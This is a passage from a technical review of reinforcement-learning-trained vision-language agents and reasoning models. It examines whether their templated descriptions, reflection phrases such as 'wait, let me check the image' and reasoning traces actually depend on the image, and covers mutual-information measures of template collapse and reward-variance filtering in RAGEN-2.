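We would expect smaller differences if the text had no bearing on the moves. Wang and colleagues think the coordinates were unreliable because the model has trouble locating things precisely in an image. If wrong coordinates then led to wrong moves, the agent was using its text. But an unfamiliar format could also slow learning for other reasons, and we cannot rule this out from the scores alone.

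The other comparison removes the judge's reward for accurate descriptions and predictions. Li and colleagues found that without this reward, VAGEN-Full's success fell from 0.79 to 0.63 in Sokoban, but only from 0.72 to 0.70 in FrozenLake. This fits the idea that accurate sentences help the agent in Sokoban and do little for it in FrozenLake. However, the reward trains the same network that chooses the moves, so it could improve the moves by teaching the network to see the board better, even if the agent never relies on the sentences it writes.

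Li and colleagues also point out that an agent may learn to describe a dead end perfectly without realising that it should have taken a different path. An accurate description is useful only if it affects which action the agent chooses.

### Shorthand or lost reasoning?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the stock phrasing may be an efficient way of writing for tasks that end in a choice between a few actions, or that it may mean the reasoning has become less diverse and creative.

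The case for shorthand is strongest in navigation. "I will move forward-left to reach the pot" includes an object and a direction, and a longer description of the kitchen would probably not improve the next move. An outcome reward gives the agent no reason to vary the rest of the sentence. Human experts also use fixed phrases for routine reports, which work as long as the details that change are accurate.

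The strongest evidence that reasoning was lost comes from FrozenLake, where the agent makes the same prediction whether or not it is about to reach the gift. The two false Sokoban sentences are weaker evidence, though not the weakest.

Falling entropy is compatible with both interpretations. An agent that always writes the correct direction is almost certain of that word on every board, so its entropy is close to zero, but so is the entropy of an agent that writes "left" on every board. Distinguishing them requires comparing what the agent writes across different pictures, as measures of mutual information do.

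Success rates don't distinguish them either. Wei and colleagues' card-playing agent and the VAGEN agents all settled on stock sentences, but the card player won very few games and the VAGEN agents succeeded more often. The card player named the same number whatever the state of the game, while the navigation agent changed the object and direction within a fixed sentence structure. The warning sign is therefore repetition of a word that should change with the situation, and repetition in the rest of the sentence is much less worrying.

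To decide between the interpretations, researchers could apply the tests of truth, grounding and use to single words:

1. **Score the changeable words separately.** Suppose the box is to the left, to the right, above and below the player on 100 boards each. An agent that always writes "left" is correct on 100 of the 400. An agent with a working shorthand should be correct on nearly all of them. The Sokoban agent might do well on the position of the box and poorly on the position of the target.
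2. **Move one object.** The researcher keeps the player and the box in place, moves the target and draws a new picture. If the sentence about the target stays the same when it should change, the agent is ignoring that part of the image.
3. **Edit one word.** The researcher replaces "left" with "right" in the agent's text and checks whether the moves change accordingly.

An agent could pass the first two tests and fail the third. Its sentences would then be accurate but play no part in its choice of moves. They would still help someone who wants to know what the agent can see, but not someone who wants to know why it moved.

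### How much the printed sentences can establish

Reading sentences from successive checkpoints takes little effort and can reveal things that success rates don't show. The VAGEN agents made false predictions late in training, even though their success had risen a great deal. Two boards with the same written prediction are enough to show that the prediction can be wrong for one of them. Comparing checkpoints also shows that the agents' phrasing changed during training, which a sample from the finished agent could not show.

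Wang and colleagues selected the 24 sentences in the appendix and do not report how often each pattern occurred, which weakens the evidence. The sample has four early and four late sentences from each of three tasks, and none from the robot or drawing tasks. They also describe no written rules for deciding whether a sentence counts as accurate, templated or erratic. Without such rules, a reader may easily judge a fluent late sentence more kindly than a clumsy early one that is no less accurate.

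Two of the four late Sokoban sentences are false, but these are selected examples, so they show that false sentences occur, not how often. Even if the four were a random sample, the true share of false sentences could plausibly be anywhere between 7% and 93%.

The early and late sentences also come from different positions, so some of the apparent change may come from easier or harder boards. The examples omit the agent's moves, so a reader cannot check whether the agent did what it wrote. Wang and colleagues did not edit any text or swap any images to see what would follow, so the examples are not direct evidence of whether the agents used their text.

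It is also unclear how far the patterns extend to other models. In Sokoban, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family had a success rate of 0.63 as a plain WorldModeling agent and 0.92 with the full VAGEN method. For InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family, the rate rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. Wang and colleagues do not compare what these models wrote.

A better version of the study would give the agent the same few hundred boards, chosen in advance, at every checkpoint. Researchers could save each description, prediction and list of moves, then compare the descriptions and predictions with the simulator's record. This would show whether the late sentences became more accurate or only more uniform. It would not need new technology. Wang and colleagues already built most of what it requires, since one version of their reward turns the agent's sentences into lists of positions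 and scores them against the true ones.

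## Reflection, backtracking and looking again at the image

By the end of training, the VAGEN agents wrote short stock sentences. Other vision-language models write much longer traces, in which they seem to catch a mistake, give up on a plan or return to the picture. A model can write "let me check the image again" without taking anything new from the image, so such passages alone are weak evidence of real reasoning, although researchers often present them as signs of it. Most of the evidence comes from models that answer a question about an image rather than agents that act over many turns.

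### What the habits look like

Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Open Vision Reasoner*, matched four habits known from text-only reasoning with visual versions.

| Habit in text | Visual version | Typical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking: dropping an approach that has failed | Returning to the image after noticing a possible mistake | "Let me see the image again." |
| Setting subgoals | Dividing the picture into parts and taking each in turn | "Let's first look at the numbers on the left." |
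| Verification: checking an intermediate result | Checking a conclusion against the image before going on | "I will now verify this against the image." |
| Backward chaining: working back from the desired result | Starting from a conclusion and looking for evidence of it | "To get this answer, I need to find an object that..." |

A model that can zoom in on an image may also show patterns of behavior that do not depend on wording. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2025) describes visual search, in which the model scans several regions for clues; comparison, in which it zooms in on one object after another; and confirmation, in which it zooms in to check something it is uncertain about. The paper illustrates these patterns with individual examples.

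### How researchers count them

The easiest method is to search for keywords. Ma, Chern and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Scaling for Vision Language Models*, used a list of 15, including "re-check", "wait" and "yet". *SFT or RL?* (2025) used eight to find "aha moments", a popular name for the point where a model detects its own mistake. Its program also matched keywords inside longer words, so it would count an aha moment in "the lamp stands against the wall" because "against" contains "again".

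Keyword counts can also underestimate reflection. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) suppressed these keywords in text-only models and found that the models could still check their work with different wording. Larger models did so more reliably than smaller ones.

Many researchers use a language model to judge reasoning traces. *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to look for backtracking and verification, with a prompt to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". This wording encourages overcounting. A judge that sees only the trace can recognise text that reads like a check, but it cannot tell whether the model looked at the image.

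A single count of reflection can hide differences in what the model is reflecting on. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) counted reflection on the image separately from reflection on the model's own argument. Reflection on the argument peaked around the middle of a trace, while reflection on the image faded as the trace went on.

When a trace contains coordinates, people can check them by hand. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) reported such a check for ViGoRL, a model that attaches a point in the image to each reasoning step. Human judges found that 73% of the points matched the thing described.

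### An early visual "aha moment"

The phrase became popular through DeepSeek's text-only models. In one published trace, a model stops while solving an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts to re-evaluate its work.

In March 2025, Zhou, Li and colleagues reported what they called the first successful replication in a vision-language model, in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*. They started from Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model without supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO on synthetic questions about where objects are. They rewarded only correct answers and correct formatting. Accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of counting, depth and spatial relations, rose from 31% to 59%. Responses got shorter at first, then longer.

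Zhou and colleagues' evidence for reflection was a single printed example. After concluding that a bed was not above a doorway, the model wrote, "But wait! I can think of something else." They do not report how often such reflection occurred or whether it improved the answers.

The gain in accuracy is hard to attribute to reflection. Before training, the model got 0.16% of the depth questions right, far below chance, so much of the improvement probably came from learning to give a usable answer. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the model reached 58%.

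Zhou and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the instruction-tuned version of the model, which then wrote trivial reasoning. Asked which of two objects was closer, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each, then named one without measuring. Yet every variant of this model scored above 63%, better than the model with the aha moment. Rewarding length made the instruction-tuned model's responses longer but left accuracy about the same.

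### Habits that came from examples

Papers often call these habits emergent, meaning they arose during training without anyone teaching them. To test this claim, we need to know what the starting model already did, which examples it was trained to imitate and which behaviours earned extra reward.

Sarch and colleagues give the clearest breakdown of these behaviours. They used GPT-4o to count each one in answers to 300 questions from SAT-2, a test of spatial reasoning. The figures are averages per answer.

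| Model | Regions examined | Visual subgoals | Visual checks | Backtracking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.44 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 38% |
| The same model after ordinary GRPO | 1.8 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 48% |
| ViGoRL without coordinates | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 58% |
| ViGoRL | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model | 2.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 65% |

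Ordinary reinforcement learning produced no backtracking. ViGoRL learned to backtrack from examples. A 72-billion-parameter model first explored 1,500 questions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries many lines of reasoning and spends more effort on the promising ones. Sarch and colleagues turned the results into about 30,000 traces. In some, they joined a failed attempt to a successful one with a phrase such as "wait, that seems off". The smaller model imitated these traces before reinforcement learning began.

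A version of ViGoRL that can zoom also received a direct reward for visual search. Each zoom at least 10 pixels away from all earlier ones added 0.2 to the reward, for up to four zooms.

Examples alone were not enough, because the version without coordinates had the same kind of preparation and hardly backtracked. The table has no counts taken after imitation but before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell which stage caused the difference.

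It is also unclear how much backtracking helped. The small model scored 63.3% on SAT-2 when it imitated direct solutions without search, and 62.9% with the full method. On BLINK, a less familiar test, the scores were 46.2% and 48.5%, but each has a margin of error of 2.3 points.

In Open Vision Reasoner, Wei, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about two million text-only examples from DeepSeek-R1, then used PPO on text and image problems, rewarding only right answers. Sentences about looking at the image again were common from the start of fine-tuning. They became rarer early in reinforcement learning and later more common than ever. The researchers' measure of how far a habit had transferred from text to images rose from 2.5% to 17.3% for backtracking but stayed near zero for verification.

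DeepSeek-R1 wrote phrases such as "let me see the image" even when solving text-only problems. Wei, Zhao and colleagues call this mental imagery and think their model quickly connected it to real pictures. A simpler explanation is that the model first learned a phrase. During the imitation stage, its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture, fell from 86.1 to 82.5. Reinforcement learning raised it only to 83.2. The model was therefore writing about looking again while getting worse at reporting what was there, although it improved on another hallucination test.

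The traces in *SFT or RL?* have a similar origin. DeepSeek-R1 wrote them from captions and was instructed to answer as if it were looking at the picture, without ever mentioning the text.

Visual reflection increased again late in reinforcement learning, which imitation cannot explain. Only right answers earned reward, so looking at the image again may have helped the model answer correctly. But the average response also grew from about 7,000 tokens to more than 12,000 during this stage, and longer responses have more room for reflection.

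### Reflection, length and chance

Ma and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of mathematics problems with pictures, running each combination of model and problem set three times. In all four combinations, the share of answers containing a reflective word rose and fell with response length.

Part of this link arises because longer answers have more chances to contain a word on the list. Suppose every 100 words have a 5% chance of containing one. A 200-word answer then has about a 10% chance of counting as reflective, and an 800-word answer about 34%, even though the underlying rate is the same. Counting reflective words per 100 words would be a fairer measure.

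Length depended on the model, the data and even the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Differences between runs grew late in training. Some of the increase in reflection seen in a single run, like the one behind the 2B aha moment, could therefore be due to chance.

Only a minority of answers contained reflection, and most of the gain in accuracy came from answers without it. In one combination, reflective answers became more common, but their accuracy stayed at 20–30%. In two others, responses became shorter while accuracy rose. Ma and colleagues also note that base models already show aha moments, and conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies this behaviour instead of creating it. This conclusion fits their mathematics problems better than the spatial questions in the ViGoRL study, where the base model never backtracked, so ordinary GRPO had no backtracking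 to amplify.

### How DeepEyes learned to zoom

DeepEyes is stronger evidence of emergence, because the model had no worked examples to imitate. Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO for 80 steps. The model could give the coordinates of a region of the image and receive an enlarged crop, up to six times per question.

For questions about small details, the researchers knew where the relevant object was. They scored each crop by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the crop and the true box divided by the total area the two cover. A crop of the right size that is half a width off scores 0.33. The training went through three stages:

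- **Steps 0–20:** The model zoomed more often, but usually in the wrong place. Its responses became longer and then much shorter.
- **Steps 20–45:** It zoomed very frequently. Its aim and accuracy improved.
- **Steps 45–80:** It zoomed less and wrote less, while its aim and accuracy stayed high.

Much of the setup encouraged zooming. The researchers invited it in the system prompt and kept only those fine-detail questions that the model could solve when given the right region. A right answer also earned a bonus if the model had zoomed at least once. Without the bonus, the model soon stopped zooming. When wrong answers could earn the bonus too, it kept zooming at a low, steady rate.

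The more accurate crops and the later drop in the number of zooms are more plausibly emergent. The reward did not measure whether a crop covered the object, and it gave the same bonus for one zoom as for six.

Zooming also explains little of the improvement on V*, a visual search test. The score rose from 71.2% to 90.1%, but the model that had given up zooming still reached 87.4%. The benefit was clearer on HR-Bench 8K, which uses very large images. DeepEyes scored 72.6% there, compared with 60.8% for a version trained to reason only in text. A separate test is needed to determine whether DeepEyes uses what its crops show.

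A model can also learn to look more without any bonus for looking. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), outcome-only GRPO increased the number of frames a video-editing agent viewed from 32 to 84 without lengthening its reasoning. Adding a process reward made explicit self-correction more frequent, while adding suggestions at each turn made it much rarer. How often such an agent writes that it is correcting itself therefore depends heavily on the reward design.

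### Does reflection improve the answer?

Accuracy after reflection can overstate how much reflection helped. Suppose a model answers 155 of 200 questions correctly, then reflects on all 200. Reflection corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 15 right ones. The model ends up with 160 right answers, or 80%, only five more than before.

*Bridging Modality Disconnect in Self-Reflection via Closed-Loop Visually Grounded Verification* (2026) counted how often reflection corrected a wrong answer and how often it spoiled a right one. Its system adds markers to the image before the model tries again, and it reflected on about a fifth of the questions in MM-Vet, a general test. Reflection spoiled a right answer in 3.5% of these cases. Training reduced the share that stayed wrong from 28.5% to about 2.5%. This is good evidence that reflection can help when it brings new visual information, but weaker evidence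 about reflective text written without marking the image.

*MIRA* (2026), which trains models on misleading context, reports how often reflection does harm. On 1,000 MathVista problems, an ordinary GRPO model reflected in 4.1% of its answers and made three false corrections. The answers with reflection were right 85% of the time, compared with 73% for all its answers. That gap may only mean the model reflected on easier problems.

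Wu and colleagues found no measurable gain from aha moments in five models trained by reinforcement learning. Answers with an aha moment were right 28% to 66% of the time, depending on the model, which is close to the models' best scores on a geometry test (31% to 62%). They also asked each model to choose the best of its own answers, with and without the image. Three models chose slightly better with the image, and two chose better without it. The models gained so little from the image when checking their answers that their visual verification is probably weak.

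Another approach is to plant a mistake and see whether the model catches it. *Sherlock* (Ding and Zhang, 2025) used a language model to corrupt one influential step in the first half of a trace, then let the vision-language model continue. On MathVista, VL-Rethinker, which learned through reinforcement learning, used a reflective word in only 9.4% of cases. Its overall accuracy fell to about 25% after the planted mistakes, but 64% of the answers with a reflective word were right, so reflection may have helped when it happened. For LLaVA-CoT, which learned from examples, only 28% of the reflective answers were right.

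The most direct test is to remove the reflective words. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented two visual reasoning models from writing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "check".

| Test | Kimi-VL: accuracy | Kimi-VL: length | QvQ-72B: accuracy | QvQ-72B: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 61.3% → 58.7% | −51% | 65.8% → 63.8% | −21% |
| MMMU | 57.0% → 55.2% | −40% | 66.9% → 66.7% | −21% |
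| MathVista | 71.5% → 69.4% | −43% | 73.5% → 70.9% | −30% |
| EMMA-mini | 34.8% → 27.5% | −60% | 32.0% → 28.0% | −26% |

The models evidently did not need much of the text that normally follows these words. The losses were largest on EMMA-mini, the hardest test, so some of the text probably mattered. But the ban also covered ordinary words such as "but", "other" and "now", and the researchers acknowledge that it does not stop reflection entirely. A cleaner test would delete one reflective sentence at a time and let the model continue from there.

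Reflective examples may be useful in training even if reflection itself corrects few mistakes. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that training text-only models on more reflection mainly improved their first answers. Adding more examples of successful correction did not make the models better at correcting wrong answers.

### Does the model look again?

Researchers can test whether a model really returns to the image by changing the image when the model writes that it will look. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) made 800 pairs of similar pictures in which the same question has a different answer for each picture. They had a model reason about one picture, then added "Wait, let me check the image again", replaced the picture and let the model continue.

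All 15 models did much worse than when they saw only the second picture. The largest, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, fell from 88.8% to 34.1%. Its Instruct version, which does less reasoning by default, fell only from 81.1% to 61.3%. Swapping the picture at one of the model's own reflective phrases gave similar or worse results in most cases, so the added sentence did not cause the drop.

The models could still read the new picture. When a user told the largest model in a new turn to check the image again, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. In a smaller model, doubling the attention weights on the image, which control how strongly the model draws on it, raised accuracy from 36.6% to 54.8%. This is causal evidence that the smaller model had been using the picture too little.

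The test is somewhat unfair, because pictures do not normally change mid-response and it is somewhat reasonable for a model to rely on what it has already written. An agent's picture changes after every action, but the new one normally arrives in a new turn, which is closer to the condition in which the models recovered. The failure may therefore be less severe for agents.

Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Recompute or Reuse?*, used the same pairs to find out what the models rely on instead. They deleted the sentences in the old trace that described evidence from the first picture. Across 16 models, this raised the share of right answers for the new picture by 44 percentage points more than deleting the same amount of other text. The written observations therefore affected the answer, and the models kept relying on them even when they were no longer true.

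Even a corrected answer could depend on the old trace. In cases where the model had switched to the right answer, Fan and colleagues removed the new evidence it had written but left the picture in place. The model returned to the old answer 69% of the time, compared with 7% when it had never seen the old trace. Blocking access to the old trace while the model examined the new picture raised the share of right answers from 35% to 54% in five models. Changing only the prompt did not reliably improve results, so telling a model to look again may not always work as well as it did for Shi and colleagues.

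Training may be able to make reflection more selective. In *OPD-Aha* (2026), a model learned from corrections to its own flawed reasoning. At first, words such as "wait" became more likely everywhere. Later, they remained much more likely only at the points where the model then reflected, which the paper interprets as places where its explanation conflicted with the image. This is better evidence of learned reflection than an increase in how often such words appear, though a model can reflect at the right point and still make the wrong correction.

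## Reasoning that stops depending on the image

Swapping the image shows whether a trained model still uses it. Repeating this check throughout training is harder. A run in RAGEN-2 collects 128 rollouts at each of up to 400 updates, so it can produce more than 50,000. During training, researchers commonly monitor only reward and entropy.

In RAGEN-2, released in April 2026, Wang and colleagues found that an agent's reasoning can become less and less related to its input while the agent's entropy stays stable. They call this template collapse and propose an explanation, a remedy and a way to measure it. Most of their agents read text instead of images, so there is less evidence about images.

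### The echo trap

A year earlier, much of the same team had described a simpler failure in text-only agents. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which the agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine, Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise, so its average payout is higher, at 0.25.

Before training, the agent wrote varied guesses about what the arms' names might mean, for example that dragons suggest strength and reliability. By step 150, it wrote "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon" and close variants of it, without giving a reason. Dragon is the better arm, so the choice was good. Wang and colleagues call this pattern an echo trap. The agent trains on its own output, and phrases that happened to earn reward become more common until they replace the rest.

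They looked for early warnings of collapse in the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting point. In a FrozenLake run with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, the two fell together near step 10, so the spread gave no warning. They also expected entropy to decline steadily in a healthy run and treated sudden rises as a bad sign.

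RAGEN also contains a clear example of an agent being rewarded despite bad reasoning. In one Sokoban game, the agent wrote that it had reached the target and needed to push it, although the player was below the box and targets do not move. Two of its three moves ran into a wall. The other happened to push the box up beside the target, and the agent won two turns later.

### Variety and dependence

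RAGEN-2 separates two things that a single measure of variety mixes together. Let X be everything the agent has received or written before it reasons on a given turn, including the prompt, the observations and its own earlier text. Let Z be the reasoning it writes next. A standard identity from information theory gives

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the entropy of the reasoning across all inputs. H(Z|X), the conditional entropy, measures how much the reasoning varies when the agent sees the same input repeatedly. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

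Suppose the box in Sokoban is equally likely to be to the left or right of the player. We can measure entropy in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss (0.69 in the units used earlier).

One agent has four ways of writing that it will push the box to the target and picks one at random, whichever side the box is on. Its conditional entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its total entropy is also 2 bits, so the mutual information is 2 − 2 = 0, and someone who reads its text learns nothing about the board.

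Another agent always writes "The box is on the left" for one board and "The box is on the right" for the other. The board determines the sentence, so the conditional entropy is zero. The total entropy is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely boards.

A researcher who judges the agents by entropy would prefer the one with four paraphrases, but only the other agent's text depends on the board. Two more agents illustrate the remaining regimes that RAGEN-2 defines.

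| What the agent writes | Conditional entropy | Mutual information | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two phrasings for each board | 1 bit | 1 bit | Diverse reasoning |
| The same four phrasings for both boards | 2 bits | 0 | Template collapse |
| One fixed sentence for each board | 0 | 1 bit | Compressed reasoning |
| One fixed sentence for both boards | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

The agents in the top two rows both have a total entropy of 2 bits, so measuring the variety of the text pooled from all boards would also fail to separate them.

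The echo trap and the thought collapse of the card-playing agent that kept writing that it should append 10 both resemble low-entropy collapse. Entropy would fall in both cases, so a researcher has some chance of noticing. Template collapse is harder to notice because the wording keeps changing.

### Where the VAGEN sentences belong

Entropy fell steadily in the VAGEN runs, so the agents' late stock sentences belong to the two low-entropy regimes, not to template collapse in the strict sense. "I will move forward-left to reach the pot" is compressed reasoning, because the object and the direction change with the situation. "The player will be at the position of the gift" looks like low-entropy collapse, since the agent wrote it for two different states.

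The agent's other late FrozenLake sentences did vary with the board, so the "gift" sentence shows only a local loss of dependence on the image. In navigation, the instructions tell the agent which object to find, so the word "pot" could come from them rather than from the image. Only the direction has to come from what the agent has seen.

For vision-language agents, X contains text as well as images, so an agent in a navigation task could have high mutual information just by copying the object's name. To measure grounding, a researcher would have to compare traces for different pictures with the same instructions. Sokoban and FrozenLake come close to this because the rules are the same on every board. On later turns, though, X also includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so repeating a phrase from it could also raise the mutual information. RAGEN-2 includes versions of the measure that avoid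 this problem by using only the first turn.

### Scoring a trace against every input in the batch

Nobody can calculate the mutual information of long texts exactly, because that would require the probability of every trace the model might write. Wang and colleagues estimate it from rollouts that training has already produced:

1. Take P inputs and G reasoning traces for each. The main RAGEN-2 runs use 8 inputs and 16 traces.
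2. For each trace, calculate how probable the model finds that exact text after its own input, and then after each other input in the batch. With 8 inputs and 128 traces, this gives 1,024 scores.
3. Count how often a trace is most probable under its own input. This share is the retrieval accuracy. If the text does not depend on the input, it should be about 1/P, which is 12.5% with 8 inputs and 1.6% with 64.
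4. For a finer estimate, compare the trace's probability under its own input (the matched score) with its average probability across the batch (the marginal score).

The finer estimate for one trace is

(1/length) × [log p(Z | own input) − log(average of p(Z | input) over the batch)]

and the overall figure is the average over all traces. In the two-board example, the sentence "The box is on the left" has a probability of 1 on its own board and 0 on the other, so the average is ½. Before the division by length, the estimate is log₂ 1 − log₂ ½ = 1 bit. Each of the four paraphrases has a probability of ¼ on both boards, so its matched and marginal scores are equal and the estimate is zero. Both results match the exact values.

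The two measures react differently to stock sentences. If two 20-token sentences differ only in "left" and "right", retrieval accuracy can be perfect, but the estimate is only 0.05 bits per token. Before it is divided by length, the estimate cannot exceed log P, or 3 bits with 8 inputs, so an agent that writes just enough to tell eight boards apart scores as well as one that describes every wall.

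When Wang and colleagues trained text-only agents without their remedy, retrieval accuracy fell well before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Checking the format did not help either, because some runs followed the required layout almost perfectly and still had low mutual information.

### Why the dependence might fade

The explanation in RAGEN-2 starts from two gradients in each training update. The task gradient makes a trace more or less probable depending on its advantage. The regularisation gradient comes from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, and does not depend on rewards.

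When all the rollouts from a board earn similar rewards, the task gradient has little to work with. Wang and colleagues prove that

size of the task gradient ≤ C × √Var(R|X)

where Var(R|X) is the variance of the reward among rollouts from one input, and C depends on how sensitive the traces' probabilities are to the model's parameters. With C fixed, cutting the variance to a quarter halves the limit. With no variance, the task gradient vanishes and regularisation determines the whole update. Wang and colleagues describe this as a low signal-to-noise ratio.

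The identity for entropy shows how an entropy bonus could erase the dependence on the input. The bonus encourages variety on each board but not differences between boards. The agent with two phrasings for each board can raise its conditional entropy from 1 bit to 2 by using all four phrasings on both boards. Its total entropy stays at 2 bits, so its mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0. Partial drift also reduces mutual information, and RAGEN-2 proves that an agent that writes from a shared template 30% of the time keeps at most 70% of the original amount.

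GRPO adds a further problem because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 15 of 16 Sokoban rollouts fail with the same reward, and the last also fails but takes one fewer step, so its reward is 0.1 higher. That rollout gets an advantage of about 3.9, the same as if it had been the only one to solve the puzzle. If the reward is noisy, the update can then reinforce a chance difference as strongly as a real success.

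Wang and colleagues sorted training inputs into six groups by reward variance. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the regularisation gradient was about the same in all six groups. This confirms that regularisation has more relative influence when rewards hardly vary, but it does not yet show that regularisation makes the reasoning stop depending on the input.

### Training on one quartile at a time

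In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues changed which inputs the agent learns from. They sorted Sokoban boards by reward variance at each step, divided them into quartiles and trained a separate agent on each quartile.

| Boards used for training | Success | Mutual-information score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quartile | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
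| Third quartile | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest reward variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The mutual-information score falls at every step. Success also falls, except for a negligible rise at the end, though RAGEN-2 describes both declines as monotonic. Entropy helps little, since it is similar in the best and worst quartiles for mutual information.

This is good evidence that reward variance affects both learning and dependence on the input. It is weaker evidence for the role of the KL and entropy terms, because boards with low reward variance are usually ones the agent always solves or always fails, and it may learn less from them for that reason alone. The fall is also far from total. If these scores are retrieval accuracies, even 0.73 is well above the 12.5% expected by chance.

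Another experiment made FrozenLake more random, so rewards varied for reasons unrelated to the agent's reasoning. Success and mutual information fell while conditional entropy rose, as the explanation predicts.

Other results in RAGEN-2 count against the claim that the KL and entropy terms are the main cause. The starting model's reasoning normally depends on its input, so a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to that model should help preserve this dependence. The paper proves a version of this in an appendix. Wang and colleagues also report that mutual-information scores stayed stable in runs with KL or entropy regularisation but fell sharply in the unfiltered baseline.

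A decisive test would be to repeat the lowest-variance run with the KL penalty and entropy bonus switched off. If mutual information stayed high, regularisation would be the cause of the earlier drop, but if it still fell, weak or noisy task gradients would be the more likely cause.

### Filtering out uninformative boards

The remedy is to skip inputs whose rollouts all earn similar rewards. At each update, the method ranks the inputs by reward variance and keeps the smallest group that accounts for 90% of the total variance. For example, if eight boards have variances of 5, 4, 3, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total is 13, and 90% of that is 11.7. The top three add up to 12, so the agent learns only from those three. RAGEN had already used a cruder version that kept a fixed share of the inputs.

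RAGEN-2 tested filtering on a text-only model and on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which received the game state either as text or as an image. The table gives the text-only model's peak success rates with PPO and the success rates reported for the vision-language model.

| Agent | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model, 3B | 12.9% → 28.9% | 67.0% → 77.9% |
| Vision-language model, text input | 53.0% → 59.0% | 16.0% → 69.5% |
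| Vision-language model, image input | 65.0% → 77.0% | 19.5% → 79.0% |

With images, filtering added 12.0 points in Sokoban and 59.5 in FrozenLake. The FrozenLake gain is large mainly because the unfiltered agent did so badly. In VAGEN, the same base model reached 71% on a similar game without this filter, so the unfiltered run in RAGEN-2 probably failed because of a problem that filtering happened to fix. The Sokoban gain may be a better guide to what filtering adds to a run that is already working.

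RAGEN-2 reports no mutual-information scores for the image runs. Those runs show that filtering can help an agent that sees images win more often, but not whether its reasoning had stopped depending on the image or whether filtering restored the dependence. Scoring first-turn traces against the other boards in the batch would be an easy way to check.

The benefit also varied in the text-only runs. With GRPO, filtering lowered FrozenLake success by 3 points in one comparison and 5 in another. In the second comparison, reward variance was similar across inputs, so the filter had no clear group of uninformative ones to remove. Filtering also lost most of its advantage in very random versions of FrozenLake, where high reward variance may only reflect luck.

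Training on more boards may provide some of the same gain without filtering. With 8 Sokoban boards and 16 rollouts each, filtering raised the success rate from 15.6% to 23.6%. Using 128 different boards with one rollout each also reached 23.6% without filtering. However, filtering cut the time per update by 26–41%.

### How well the score tracks success

Wang and colleagues compared each measure with the agents' success across runs with different amounts of filtering, KL penalty and entropy bonus. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation with success was +0.39 for a version of the mutual-information estimate that samples turns from the whole game, and between −0.11 and −0.14 for the entropy measures.

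Mutual information predicted performance better than entropy did, and higher entropy went with slightly worse performance. But the correlation between mutual information and performance was modest (+0.39), so many runs would still rank differently on the two. Filtering may also have improved both separately, without either causing the other.

Retrieval accuracy and task success diverge sharply in some of RAGEN-2's own comparisons. Wang and colleagues tried twelve ways of filtering in Sokoban. The agent with the highest success rate (45%) had the lowest retrieval accuracy (0.36), and the agent with the lowest success rate (16%) had the highest retrieval accuracy (0.91). Across all twelve, the rank correlation is about −0.16. Twelve runs are too few to overturn the broader result, but they do show that high retrieval accuracy does not guarantee a high success rate.

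In another comparison, Wang and colleagues kept all the boards but trained only on each board's best and worst rollouts. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. So an agent can get better at a game while its text becomes less informative about the board, which is unsurprising if its moves rely partly on information it never writes down.

### What a high score can hide

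The score uses the tested model's own probabilities, so it has the advantage of reflecting that model's habits instead of another model's guesses about them. But the way the model assigns probabilities changes during training, so a difference in score between two checkpoints may partly reflect how sharply each checkpoint's probabilities separate similar inputs.

The score also counts any dependence on the image, whether or not a reader could notice it. Suppose an agent begins with "Now" when the box is on the left and "Next" when it is on the right, and then writes the same template. The opening word carries a full bit of information about the board, so the score would be as high as if the agent had named the side, though a person reading the trace would learn nothing. A better test of whether the text is informative to others would be to have an independent model or a human reader try to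 match traces to boards.

Reasoning can depend on the image and still be wrong. If an agent always swaps left and right, its reasoning has as much mutual information with the image as that of an agent that always gets them right.

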